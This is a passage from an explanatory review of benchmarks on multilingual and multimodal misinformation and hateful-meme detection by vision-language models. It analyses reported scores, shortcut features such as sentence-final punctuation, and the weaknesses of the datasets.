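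Trieu and colleagues argue that translation errors cannot explain all of the losses. With the images removed, Qwen3-VL lost 15.8 points on Welsh claims with Russian evidence and 12.6 on English claims with Welsh evidence, even though the judges had rated the Russian translations higher than the Welsh ones. But the first pairing contains two translated texts and the second only one, so the comparison is weak evidence for their argument.

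Better evidence comes from *MVL-SIB* (Schmidt, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), which used sentences professionally translated into more than 200 languages. Models saw pictures of a topic such as sports and had to choose which of four sentences was on the same topic, so guessing would score 25%. With three pictures per question, Qwen2-VL 7B (2024) scored 63% in English, 39% in Hausa and 35% in Umbundu, a language of Angola. GPT-4o (2024) scored 87%, 85% and 61%. GPT-4o's Hausa score shows that the translated sentences still conveyed their topics, so Qwen2-VL did worse in Hausa because it failed to understand them. Nobody has published a similar check of MOCHEG-XL's Māori and Tigrinya texts using a strong model. Recognising a topic is also much easier than checking a fact, and is less affected by translation errors.

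The models could be failing to understand the text or failing to connect it with the picture. Trieu and colleagues emphasise the connection, but acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the two. Their test without images suggests that understanding the text is the larger problem for Qwen3-VL. When the evidence was in Welsh instead of English, the model lost 12.6 points without images and 11.8 with them (on different sets of claims). In six pairings of non-English texts, adding images raised its accuracy by an average of 5.5 points. Schmidt and colleagues found a mixed pattern when they replaced the pictures with the name of the topic. Between English and the lowest-resource languages, GPT-4o-mini (2024) lost 12 points when it had to choose a picture to match five sentences, and 7 when it chose a topic name. When it had to choose a sentence instead, it lost 11 points matching it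 to a single picture and 15 matching it to a topic name.

### Larger models

Trieu and colleagues state that large proprietary models handle other languages much better, but they cite the developers' own evaluations and did not run such a model on MOCHEG-XL. Text-only tests partly support this claim. For *DeepSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) commissioned professional translations of existing tests into Southeast Asian languages, including Javanese. One test asks questions about a passage, which resembles reading evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026) scored 88 in English and averaged 82 across eight low-resource languages, while Qwen2.5 7B (2024) fell from 72 to 38.

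*AfrIFact* (2026) found a larger gap for fact-checking in African languages. With evidence supplied, GPT-5.2 scored 98 in English and averaged 82 across ten of them, while Gemma 3 12B (2025) scored 83 in English and averaged 52. So the near-chance results in MOCHEG-XL come from small models and should not be applied to the frontier models of late 2026. Even so, a model can be far above chance in a language and still make many more errors there than in English. Neither test includes pictures, so they don't show how well a current frontier model would do on MOCHEG-XL.

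### Correcting the model's internal representation

Trieu and colleagues also tried to repair the small models without retraining them. At each layer, a VLM represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Their method, ORBIT, assumes that translating a passage shifts its hidden states in a fairly consistent direction, which a developer can measure and partly reverse. For the evidence, it works as follows:

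1. Collect examples in which the same claim, evidence and image are available in English and in the target language. Trieu and colleagues used 372. The method does not need their labels.
2. Run the model on the English version of example $i$, and average the hidden states of the evidence tokens at the eighth layer. Call the result $\mu_i^{\text{en}}$.
3. Translate only the evidence, run the model again, and average in the same way to get $\mu_i^{\ell}$.
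4. Average the differences over all $N$ examples: $$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,(\mu_i^{\text{en}} - \mu_i^{\ell})$$ Here $s_i$ is 1 or −1. It reverses any difference that points away from the average of the first 16, so that examples don't cancel each other out.
5. When the model reads new evidence in the target language, add $\lambda v$ to the hidden state of every evidence token at that layer, then let the remaining layers run as usual.

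The same procedure with translated claims produces a second vector for the claim tokens. When both texts are foreign, ORBIT divides the strength $\lambda$ between the two vectors so that both shifts have the same length. Trieu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05, the smallest of six values they tried, so the method moves each hidden state by only a twentieth of the average difference from English. If translation only added a constant offset, one would expect a full correction to work best, so the assumption is probably only a rough approximation.

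The experiment compared ORBIT with two methods that first translate the text into English. One used a separate translation model with 600 million parameters, and the other used the VLM itself to translate. The table gives average accuracy over all nine claim languages.

| | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4 | LFM2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource evidence, no repair | 38.2 | 36.1 | 30.8 |
| Gain from the separate translator | +0.69 | +1.21 | +2.66 |
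| Gain from self-translation | +0.84 | +0.33 | +2.45 |
| Gain from ORBIT | +2.12 | +1.66 | +3.85 |
| English evidence, no repair | 50.0 | 46.0 | 41.8 |

ORBIT gives the largest average gain for each model, but it closes less than a fifth of the gap to English evidence for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. It closes about a third of the gap for LFM2-VL, which only brings it to 34.7%, roughly the score for always answering "refuted". Part of LFM2-VL's improvement was unrelated to language. In a check on six pairings, ORBIT raised its accuracy by 5.8 points, and adding a random vector of the same length raised it by 2.4.

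For Tigrinya evidence, the separate translator beat ORBIT on all three models. A stronger translator might also beat it in other languages, but Trieu and colleagues excluded commercial services because they wanted a method that works with limited resources. ORBIT added 19% to Qwen3-VL's running time, while the separate translator nearly doubled it and self-translation made it about twenty times as long.

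The repair also lowered Qwen3-VL's F1 score for "not enough information" by 7 to 8 points when the evidence was in English, Spanish, Russian, Vietnamese or Japanese. Trieu and colleagues think the shift pushes borderline cases towards "supported" or "refuted". A fact-checker would then get firm verdicts on claims the evidence does not settle.

The vectors may be more useful for identifying languages in which a model is likely to do badly. Across the evidence languages, the correlation between the length of Qwen3-VL's evidence vector and the model's accuracy was −0.986, meaning that the model did worse in languages whose hidden states lay further from the English ones. A developer could use this to identify risky languages without labelled posts, but would still need translated examples in each new language. The correlation also rests on fewer than ten languages.

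### Rewriting news with generative tools

A post can also become unfamiliar without changing language, because anyone can now reword a caption with a chatbot or replace a picture with an image generator. In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects detectors of misleading news. They took 2,000 genuine pairs of news photographs and captions, and 2,000 misleading pairs whose photograph and caption came from different news reports. They made three more versions of the genuine pairs, one with captions reworded by GPT-4o, one with generated pictures resembling the originals, and one with both. They treated the misleading pairs similarly, except that GPT-4o also invented false captions and an image generator made pictures to match some of them. The eight groups of 2,000 pairs form a benchmark called DriftBench.

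Li and colleagues distinguish two ways such changes can mislead a detector. In model-level drift, the model misinterprets the altered post, for instance by flagging a conflict between picture and caption where none exists. In evidence-level drift, the change disrupts the search for evidence. All six detectors they tested receive material from the web, such as the titles of pages where the picture has appeared. A newly generated picture has not appeared on any page, so the search returns loosely related pages or nothing useful.

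Three of the detectors are general-purpose VLMs: GPT-4o-mini (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and Qwen-VL-Plus (2023). The others were built for this task: CMIE (2025), SNIFFER (2024) and LEMMA (2024). The table gives, in percent, their accuracy on equal numbers of genuine and misleading posts and the share of genuine posts they recognised as genuine.

| Detector | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, new picture | Genuine posts recognised, original | Genuine posts recognised, reworded caption | Genuine posts recognised, new picture |
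|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3 | 64.4 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 35.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3 | 72.4 | 89.2 | 83.7 | 53.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 73.7 | 63.7 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 62.7 |
| CMIE | 90.9 | 72.4 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 72.8 |
| SNIFFER | 84.3 | 73.5 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 76.0 |
| LEMMA | 79.6 | 68.9 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 83.1 |

Rewording the caption barely changed performance on genuine posts, except that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 5.5 points. Replacing the picture lowered performance much more. The paper's headline figure, an average fall of 14.8 points in F1, is for new pictures with the original captions.

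GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed mainly by calling genuine posts fake, an error that would be worse on a platform where most posts are genuine. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are misleading and all of them have regenerated pictures. At the rates Li and colleagues measured, GPT-4o-mini would flag 47 of the misleading posts and 611 of the genuine ones.

Some of these are arguably not errors, though. One genuine item shows volunteers fighting a bushfire at Winmalee in Australia, and the altered version has a generated picture of a similar scene. Three graduate students reviewed a sample of the altered genuine posts and judged that 98.6% kept their core meaning, so the label stays "genuine". But many fact-checkers would object to a post that presents a generated picture as a photograph of the fire. The reworded captions don't raise this problem, so they are a cleaner test of style.

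Li and colleagues collected new evidence for each altered post, so the falls in accuracy combine both kinds of drift. They then attributed each error to one kind, finding that misreading was more common for genuine posts and poor evidence was more common for misleading ones. This attribution provides weaker support than an experiment that paired the altered posts with the original evidence, which would have measured misreading on its own.

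They tested the effect of bad evidence directly by adding a passage from GPT-4o that contradicted the truth about a post. On posts with new pictures, this cut accuracy from 64% to 45% for GPT-4o-mini, from 64% to 37% for Qwen-VL-Plus and from 69% to 42% for LEMMA, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CMIE and SNIFFER lost 3 to 6 points.

Invented posts were harder still for the specialised systems. When both the caption and the picture were fabricated, CMIE caught 23% of the misleading posts, down from 88% of the original ones, and SNIFFER caught 18%, down from 76%. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 91% to 64%. A picture made to fit a false caption has no mismatch with it to detect. However, the invented posts differ from the originals in the kind of falsehood as well as in style.

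### From translated claims to foreign news

MOCHEG-XL kept the pictures and subjects the same, so it shows that a change of language alone can bring a small model close to chance. The loss on real Tigrinya posts could be larger, since a real rumour would concern people and places that the model has rarely encountered in any language. Trieu and colleagues also mention culturally specific pictures, posts that mix languages, and noisy or conflicting evidence, all of which their data lack. The loss could also be smaller, because a fluent speaker's Tigrinya may be easier to understand than a machine translation.

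A developer also cannot measure each factor separately and add up the losses. Qwen3-VL loses 8.6 points when the claim is put into Welsh and 11.8 when the evidence is, but it loses only 12.5 when both are, rather than the sum of 20.4. If two changes of language interact this strongly, there is little reason to expect the losses from language, scenery and subject to add up.

Translated examples also keep their original labels, so these experiments cannot detect concept shift. A translated meme caption, for example, keeps its label even where readers of the new language would disagree with it. To capture these differences, researchers need material from the countries where each language is spoken, such as the claims in ten languages that Geng and colleagues gathered from 22 fact-checking organisations. In such material, however, language, subject and publisher again vary together.

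## Tests on fact-checked images from many countries

Early evidence that image classifiers do worse in some parts of the world came from simple object recognition. In 2019, researchers at Facebook tested commercial systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from many countries, and found more mistakes on objects from poorer homes. Researchers could later also measure the gap with GeoDE (2023), a set of photographs of everyday objects taken by people in six world regions. These results came from systems much weaker than current VLMs.

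*VLURes* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLMs on pictures and articles from web pages in English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu. The best model, GPT-4o (2024), scored 90.8% overall, 6.7 points below people, and open models scored lower. These results don't show whether the gap between rich and poor countries has closed, because the test compares languages rather than countries and uses different pictures for each language. Describing a picture is also a different skill from deciding whether its caption is misleading.

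### Verdicts on real claims

M4FC, the dataset that Geng and colleagues built from fact-checkers' articles, tests the second skill. It pairs 4,982 images with 6,980 claims. The articles come from 22 fact-checking organisations in 17 countries, and the images come from 159 countries. They used GPT-4o to extract each claim, its verdict and the facts about the image from the article, then corrected the test set by hand and found errors in only 0.7% of the labels. The six tasks, which follow a fact-checker's work, are extracting the claim from a screenshot, explaining why someone posted it, detecting fake images, working out an image's original context, checking a possible location, and giving a verdict of true or false.

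The table shows how often two models gave the right verdict on the English version of the claims, depending on what else they received.

| Input | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Image and claim | 60.9% | 54.8% |
| The same, plus web pages that contain the image | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| The same, plus the fact-checkers' account of the image instead of web pages | 84.9% | 78.2% |

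The precision and recall that Geng and colleagues report are consistent with these accuracies only if about 70% of the test claims were false. Always answering "false" would then be right about 70% of the time, more often than either model, even with web pages. DEFAME (2025), a system that runs GPT-4o-mini through several rounds of searching, beat that baseline with 81.2% accuracy.

The figures in the bottom row may also be too high. Geng and colleagues describe this version of the test as having the natural mix of verdicts, but only 5.9% of the claims in that mix are true. A share near 30% better fits their other version, in which GPT-4o wrote extra true claims from the fact-checkers' notes on an image's date, place, people and event. If the test included those claims, a model given the notes was checking them against the same text GPT-4o used to write them.

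### Finding out where an image came from

Even so, an image's origin probably matters a lot for the verdict, and the models were poor at working it out. Geng and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100, with partial credit for dates and places that were nearly right. The best scores among six systems were 45 for the place, 45 for the people, 30 for the date and 16 for the event. Searching the web gave limited help. After removing fact-checkers' own pages and anything published too late, Geng and colleagues had web pages for only 49% of the images. About 65% of those pages were in English, so a search may often miss what local media wrote.

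In the location test, a model receives a photograph and a candidate place and predicts whether they match. One photograph shows a canal bridge at Sart in Belgium. A satellite view confirms the location because the roads under the bridge have the same layout. Another candidate, the Ringvaart aqueduct, is wrong because it spans a four-lane highway that doesn't match the photograph. The table gives macro-F1 for three of the models. Random answers would score about 49.

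| Model | Place name | Map | Satellite view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 80.8 | 74.4 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 67.6 | 50.0 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) | 65.2 | 58.2 | 66.6 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did best when given only the name. Geng and colleagues conclude that many models can recognise a place but struggle to match it to a view from above. If so, they would probably do worst on places that rarely appear in their training data, where a fact-checker would most need the map. The test has only 72 cases, which is too few to settle this.

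### Differences between languages and years

Geng and colleagues publish no results by region or country, but they compare languages using the version of the test with extra true claims. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about as well on claims in the ten original languages as on the English versions. InternVL2.5 8B (2024) and Llama 3.2 11B (2024) did markedly worse on the original languages, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B did slightly better. No model reached an F1 of 80% in either setting.

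The results for single languages are less reliable. GPT-4o-mini was weakest in Turkish, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did poorly in Spanish and Tamil. Both did well in Telugu, which was among the weakest languages for the open models. Tamil and Turkish each make up 1% of the claims, or about 50. If the test set has the same share, it contains about 15 claims in each, and one more correct verdict raises accuracy by nearly 7 points. Only one of the 22 organisations publishes in Tamil and only one in Turkish, so a low score could reflect the subjects that one newsroom covers rather than the language. The translated claims in MOCHEG-XL avoid this problem.

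Many fact-checkers outside the English-speaking world never write about claims that turn out to be true, so every Arabic claim in the original data is false. Geng and colleagues warn against training on the multilingual data, since a classifier could learn to predict the verdict from a claim's language, for example by labelling every Arabic claim false.

Newer claims were no harder for the models than older ones. The models' training data end in 2023, while the test claims run into 2024. GPT-4o-mini's quarterly F1 ranged from 71 to 76 in 2023 and from 76 to 79 in 2024. Geng and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not memorised the fact-checks. It also suggests that the models relied more on general plausibility than on knowledge of particular events, which would help explain why their verdicts were so often wrong.

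### The kinds of deception on X

The claims that fact-checkers choose to examine differ from what circulates on a platform. In M4FC, 72% of the false claims misuse an authentic image. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 26,979 posts on X from January 2021 to January 2026, each with an image and a Community Note, a correction written by other users. Of these posts, 59% are in English, and the rest are in Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, French, German and Hebrew.

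Borenstein and colleagues used a VLM, Qwen3.5 27B (2026), to sort the posts by how the image and text mislead. The largest group, with more than 7,000 posts, consists of slanted presentations. One such post announced that the chatbot DeepSeek was banned on all Apple and Google devices, above a news image about app stores in Italy and some other countries. The next largest groups were posts whose image plays no part in the deception and posts whose image shows a different event, person, place or time from the one claimed. This last kind was the most common in AMMEBA, a collection of professional fact-checks from 2022 and 2023 that Borenstein and colleagues analysed in the same way. (They left out AMMEBA items whose image played no active role, which accounts for part of the difference.)

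A classifier tuned on fact-checkers' articles may therefore check for the wrong kind of error on X. Tracing a photograph to its source can expose a false location, but it doesn't help with the DeepSeek post, where the image is accurate and the text exaggerates what it shows.

The mix also varied by language, largely because the subjects did. Portuguese posts more often used an image as decoration, which is common in false posts about sport and celebrities. Japanese posts were more often slanted, and many of these promoted pseudoscientific earthquake predictions. If a classifier did badly on Japanese posts, the cause might be the subject as much as the language.

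These figures depend on how well Qwen3.5 applied the labels. Two of the researchers checked a sample and accepted 79.3% of the model's labels for the type of deception. Acceptance ranged from 38% for staged photographs to 100% for satire, with at most 15 posts per type. Independent labelling is a stricter test, because a person who sees a proposed label may accept it as defensible even if they would have chosen a different one. On about 100 posts labelled independently, the model chose the same main type as a human expert 49% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other 65% of the time, so the categories are evidently hard even for people to apply.

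The 79.3% comes from English posts only, so the comparison between languages relies on labels in other languages that nobody has checked to the same standard. Borenstein and colleagues read some of the Japanese posts, which supports the finding about earthquakes. The study also doesn't show that Qwen3.5 can detect misinformation unaided, since the model received the Community Note when it classified posts as misleading or not.

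### A punctuation mark in Nepal

*NepOOC-M* reports much higher scores than M4FC, in a language with far less training data. Its dataset contains 545 images, mostly from Nepali fact-checkers, each paired once with a true caption and once with a false one. A classifier that combined an image network, ResNet-50 (2015), with a multilingual text network, mBERT (2018), reached a macro-F1 of 94.56. The text network alone reached 94.65.

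Both captions come with the same image, so the image can only help a classifier that compares it with each caption. This classifier did not make that comparison. Swapping the test images or replacing them with black rectangles changed at most one of 228 predictions.

The explanation was punctuation. A full stop or a danda, the vertical bar that closes a Nepali sentence, ends 97.8% of the true captions but only 10.8% of the false ones. A rule based only on the last character would therefore be right about 93.5% of the time. The table shows what happened to macro-F1 when the experimenter removed all punctuation and retrained the classifiers.

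| Classifier | Original captions | No punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model using punctuation and script | 92.5 | 66.0 |
| mBERT, text only | 94.7 | 73.9 |
| ResNet-50 and mBERT | 94.6 | 72.6 |

Without punctuation, the neural networks still beat the simple model, but that doesn't prove they relied on the meaning of the claims. The true caption is longer than the false one in 80% of pairs. Phrases such as "misleading" or "claim is false" remain in 30% of the true captions and 16% of the false ones. Some news events may also appear in both the training and test data.

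This is a shortcut feature like the broadcaster's logo, but it is harder to catch because a common safeguard, testing on a source kept out of training, can miss it. When the experimenter ran this test with two publishers, the simple model scored 98.8 on one and 96.3 on the other. The shortcut transferred because the fact-checkers share a habit, probably quoting a rumour like a headline and stating the correction as a full sentence. People who post rumours on Facebook have no reason to follow that habit, so this classifier would tend to label a false post true if it ended with a danda.

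### An Urdu benchmark

Harris, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal misinformation detection across diverse languages using RAG and LLMs*, test M&M-RAG, a system that searches the web for evidence and gives it to Qwen2-VL (2024) along with the claim and image. They report an accuracy of 94.6% across the English, Chinese and Urdu datasets combined, and about 92% for Urdu alone.

Harris and colleagues first translated the Urdu claims and evidence into English, because Qwen2-VL's support for Urdu is limited. The 92% therefore shows how an English-language system does on translated Urdu news, and neither number measures how well the model understands Urdu. Harris and colleagues also describe results as transfer from one language to another, but they trained no part of the system on any of the datasets.

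In their dataset of 21,715 Urdu headlines with images, the true items come from outlets such as Dawn News and BBC Urdu, and the fake ones come from fact-checkers. For a quarter of the fake items, the researchers machine-translated English fact-checks and journalists reviewed the translations. True headlines average 14 words and fake ones 18. A model could therefore score well by recognising what an ordinary news headline looks like. Harris and colleagues removed punctuation, source names and logos, which blocks the Nepali shortcut, but differences in length and wording remain. They did not test how well a classifier would do using only these differences.

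Another problem is that the system's search for evidence can return the article that determined a claim's label, because its trusted sites include Vishvas News, a fact-checker that also supplied fake items for the dataset. Geng and colleagues excluded such pages from M4FC. A moderator facing a new rumour would not have them either, since no fact-checker would have written about it yet.

Leaked answers cannot explain most of the score, though, because Qwen2-VL still reached 91.2% across the three datasets without any web evidence. The later Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 54.8% on M4FC with the same kind of input. The gap is more plausibly due to easier datasets than to the older model being that much better at judging truth. Qwen2-VL may also have seen some of these stories in training, since the Urdu items date from 2014 to 2023.

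### Is news about distant places more often true?

Mandava, P and Bhadra (2025), in *News about Global North considered Truthful!*, propose that some regional shortcuts come from the economics of fake news. They conjecture that when media in the Global South report on the Global North, the reports are less likely to be fake than their reports on local matters. They call this the geo-political veracity gradient, and argue for it as follows:

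1. All online news earns money from attention, and a distant event can attract plenty of it. Indian readers may follow an American election closely.
2. Fake news can also earn money by changing opinions, for example when a film producer pays someone to defame a competitor.
3. Changing opinions pays only where the audience can act on them. Few people would fund lies about an American candidate in a country whose readers can't vote in the election.
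4. Fake news should therefore be more local than news in general.

The same reasoning should apply to reports from the North about the South, but Mandava and colleagues expect a weaker effect because Northern media show less interest in the South.

Their evidence comes from text alone, mostly Indian news. "United States" appears in 5.1% of the real Indian articles and 1.2% of the fake ones, and "Britain" appears in 1.3% of the real articles and 0.3% of the fake ones. They then trained FNDNet (2020), a neural network for text, on news from one region and tested it on the other.

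| Training news | Test news | Fake articles caught | Real articles recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | Indian | 49% | 68% | 58% |
| Indian | Global North | 10% | 99% | 53% |

The bottom row fits the conjecture. A network that has learned from Indian news to treat American names as a sign of truth would call almost all American news real, and this one called 95% of the American articles real. But the datasets also differ in publisher, style and subject, any of which could have caused the failure. Mandava and colleagues did not remove the place names and retrain the network, which would have shown whether the names were responsible.

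Their word counts have a similar weakness. The real Indian articles come from general news collections, which include foreign news, while many of the fake ones come from a dataset of fake news incidents in India. This difference in sources alone could make foreign names rarer among the fakes. The Urdu benchmark shows a related pattern, with foreign trade and global events prominent in its true news, but it has the same flaw.

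M4FC offers mixed evidence. Most of its fact-checking organisations concentrate on images that supposedly show their own country, as the argument predicts, although they may simply prefer local stories. Many also examine images that supposedly show Ukraine, so a distant war can apparently attract false posts too, perhaps because some people post them just for attention. Neither M4FC nor the posts from X can be used to estimate how often claims about each place are true, because M4FC contains so few true claims and all the posts from X are misleading.

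Images taken out of context can also produce the gradient without any economic motive. *NepOOC-M* mentions an official in Nepal's Madhesh Province who presented photographs of Delhi as proof of local construction. The false caption names a place in Nepal and the true one names a foreign city. A classifier trained on many such pairs would learn that foreign names indicate truth. This would not happen with the images from two of M4FC's Indian organisations, because their real and claimed locations are all within India.

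Classifiers could thus plausibly use the gradient as a shortcut in existing datasets, but it is much less certain that the gradient exists in the news itself. A proper test would need true and false claims about both local and foreign events from the same sources and period.

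## Tests on memes from other cultures and datasets

Whether a meme is hateful can depend on who reads it, as in the owl example, while whether a bridge collapsed does not depend on who reads the report. Most tests on foreign memes mix this concept shift with unfamiliar pictures and words, but a few make it possible to roughly separate them.

### Why memes are hard

*MemeBench* (2026), a test built from Chinese and English memes, divides understanding a meme into four parts: seeing what the picture shows, identifying the people or characters, knowing the references, and reasoning about the point. A mistake in any of them can change the label. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (Van and Wu, 2025) includes a hateful meme of a couple dancing, with a caption about converting a dishwasher into a weed eater. GPT-4o (2024) described the scene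 correctly but judged the meme lighthearted. The joke appears to depend on "dishwasher" being a sexist word for a woman.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues point out in *More Than Sum of Its Parts* that combining text and an image can also remove hostility. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) give the example of a meme that reads "shoot them" and shows boys holding video-game controllers. If the boys held real guns, it would be a call for violence. Sharma and Patil collected 9,895 memes whose label depends on such a small detail. They used GPT-5.5 (2026) to propose the smallest change that would reverse each label, then filtered the results with other models and human reviewers. The change affected only the text in 7,495 memes, only the image in 1,888, and both in 512. The picture may still matter in memes where only the text changed. For example, rewording the skunk meme would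 remove its insult, even though the insult depends on the picture of the skunk.

Shared references are the part of a meme most likely to vary between countries. *MemeCULT-1K* (2026) covers 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, English and Hindi, of which 33.9% required prior cultural knowledge and 17.1% required the reader to recognise a particular person or other entity. About two-thirds of the memes therefore did not need prior cultural knowledge, even though the collection was meant to test cultural understanding.

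### The English reference point

Most research on hateful memes starts from Hateful Memes, a 2020 dataset of 10,000 English-language memes by Kiela and colleagues that includes the skunk example. *Cross-Modal Transfer from Memes to Videos* relabels these memes to train detectors of hateful video.

 

That 2025 paper could borrow the memes because their definition of hate matches the one behind one of its video collections.

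*FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the dataset with 1,000 test memes, 490 of them hateful, so always answering "not hateful" would be right 51% of the time. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 65.0% accuracy for GPT-4o (2024) without training on the task. Fine-tuning on the dataset gave 72.0% for CLIP (2021) and 78.6% for Qwen2-VL 7B (2024), and the paper's own training method raised Qwen2-VL to 82.1%.

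### Memes in six languages

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested seven general VLMs on existing datasets in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. The English dataset is Hateful Memes. Each model received the image, the caption and a definition of the task. The table shows results with English instructions and no examples for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), the best model on average.

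| Memes | Hateful share of dataset | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13% | 0.756 | 50% | 4% |
| Italian | 50% | 0.676 | 54% | 6% |
| Spanish | 17% | 0.651 | 30% | 12% |
| English | 36% | 0.650 | 52% | 22% |
| German | 58% | 0.635 | 9% | 63% |
| Bengali | 37% | 0.610 | 70% | 6% |

Gemini scored highest on the Arabic memes even though it missed half of the hateful ones. Among 1,000 memes with the dataset's mix of labels, it would catch 65 of the 130 hateful memes and wrongly flag about 35 of the 870 harmless ones. Its F1 would be about 0.57 for the hateful class and 0.94 for the harmless class, and macro-F1 averages the two. A moderator who mainly wanted to catch hate would prefer the Spanish result.

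The German result is too uncertain to use. The dataset has 179 memes, but the F1 scores and error rates that Wang and colleagues publish for Gemini are consistent with a test on only 19 of them, 11 hateful and 8 harmless. In a test that small, the rise in Gemini's score from 0.635 to 0.708 with German instructions corresponds to one more correct classification. The memes may also not be originally German, because Wang and colleagues credit them to Multi3Hate, whose content they say was translated from English sources.

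Gemini did not score best on the English memes, and GPT-4o-mini (2024) scored higher on the Italian, Arabic and Bengali memes than on the English ones. Because the datasets differ in difficulty, these rankings neither support nor refute Wang and colleagues' conclusion that VLMs converge towards Western norms. Hateful Memes contains deliberate traps, such as the skunk swapped for roses. The Spanish dataset has a third label, "inappropriate content", so a model can make more kinds of error. The Arabic dataset focuses on political propaganda and religious symbols. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with each dataset's definition of hate.

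They also fine-tuned two specialised classifiers, PromptHate (2022) and Pro-Cap (2023), on one language at a time and tested them on the others. Pro-Cap uses a VLM to describe the picture and passes the description to a text classifier. PromptHate trained on Spanish memes did well on Italian ones, perhaps because the two languages share much vocabulary, but its performance on distant languages fell far below that of the general models. That drop could come from the language, the subjects or the definitions of hate, since all three change between datasets.

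### Instructions, examples and translated captions

Wang and colleagues varied the language of the instructions and added examples. In the one-shot condition, the model saw one example per label, chosen by native speakers as typical of the local meme culture. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the six languages.

| Model | No example, English instructions | No example, native instructions | One-shot, English instructions | One-shot, native instructions |
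|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 0.663 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.621 | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.652 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| CogVLM2 19B, Chinese version (2024) | 0.482 | 0.287 | 0.435 | 0.528 |
| CogVLM2 19B, English version (2024) | 0.481 | 0.302 | 0.534 | 0.524 |
| InstructBLIP 7B (2023) | 0.314 | 0.386 | 0.583 | 0.593 |

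Without an example, native-language instructions lowered the average score of five of the seven models, although the paper's abstract recommends them. GPT-4o-mini's average fell mainly because its Arabic score dropped from 0.655 to 0.316. Wang and colleagues report that it flagged 57% of the harmless Arabic memes with Arabic instructions, up from 22% before. They suggest that it reacted to sensitive Arabic words regardless of context.

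The size of this effect is doubtful. For English memes, the "English" and "native" instructions are the same, yet the published false-alarm rates for GPT-4o-mini are 45% under one heading and 29% under the other. Either the results vary widely between identical runs or the table contains errors.

Examples helped the weaker models most. Wang and colleagues describe them as a cultural intervention, but examples also show a model the expected answer format and how memes are labeled in the dataset. On English memes, where a foreign culture cannot be the obstacle, one example per label raised InstructBLIP from 0.367 to 0.591 and GPT-4o-mini from 0.646 to 0.726. Much of the benefit is therefore probably not cultural. Pairing Arabic memes with Bengali examples, and the reverse, would have tested this.

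Moderation systems often translate a post into English before classifying it. To imitate this, Wang and colleagues ran each caption through Google Translate and left the image unchanged. They report that every model did best on the original captions. In one Arabic meme, a person reacts with exaggerated innocence to a partner's complaint, literally "You made me hate girls". Arabic readers take the complaint as a harmless exaggeration, similar to "you've scared me off dating". In English, the sentence combines "hate" with a group defined by gender, and the model labelled the meme hateful.

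Native speakers gave the Arabic-to-English translations an average of 3.75 out of 4 for preserving meaning, so mistranslation is unlikely to be the main problem in Arabic. In this meme, the translation kept the literal meaning but lost the tone. This may be why translation hurts here when it slightly helped the small fact-checking models that Trieu and colleagues tested. Literal translation preserves a fact, such as the date of a bridge collapse, more easily than a joke. Unlike a full translation system, the experiment also left any words printed in the picture in the original language, so a model could receive the same sentence in two languages.

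### The same memes judged in different countries

Testing for concept shift directly requires people in several countries to judge the same memes. Multi3Hate (2024) provides such judgments for 300 memes, each in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. On average, the labels from two countries agreed on 74% of the memes. Randomly formed groups of annotators agreed significantly more often, so individual differences do not explain all of the disagreement. Agreement was lowest between the United States and India, at 67%.

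If a classifier gives each meme a single label, 67% agreement between the American and Indian labels means its error rates against the two sets add up to at least 33 percentage points, so at least one is 16.5% or more. A platform could avoid this limit by specifying which country's standard the classifier should apply.

Five large VLMs available in 2024 agreed more closely with the American annotators than with the others, even when the meme and the instructions were in another country's main language. This is better evidence of a Western leaning than the comparison of six datasets, because the memes stay the same. But it comes from 300 memes that originated in English and from models that are now two years old.

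### Kinds of meme that models misjudge

In most collections, the style of an insult and the group it attacks vary together, so if a model fails on memes about one group, either could be the cause. Bhaskar and colleagues separated the two by making 500 memes of 25 types, such as sarcasm or visual metaphor, and producing ten versions of each that differ only in the group they mention. Two experts independently labelled the 500 originals and agreed closely. Two-thirds of the 5,000 memes are hateful.

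| Model | Macro-F1 on Hateful Memes | Macro-F1 on FBHM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 73.6 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 70.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (2025) | 68.3 | 46.0 |
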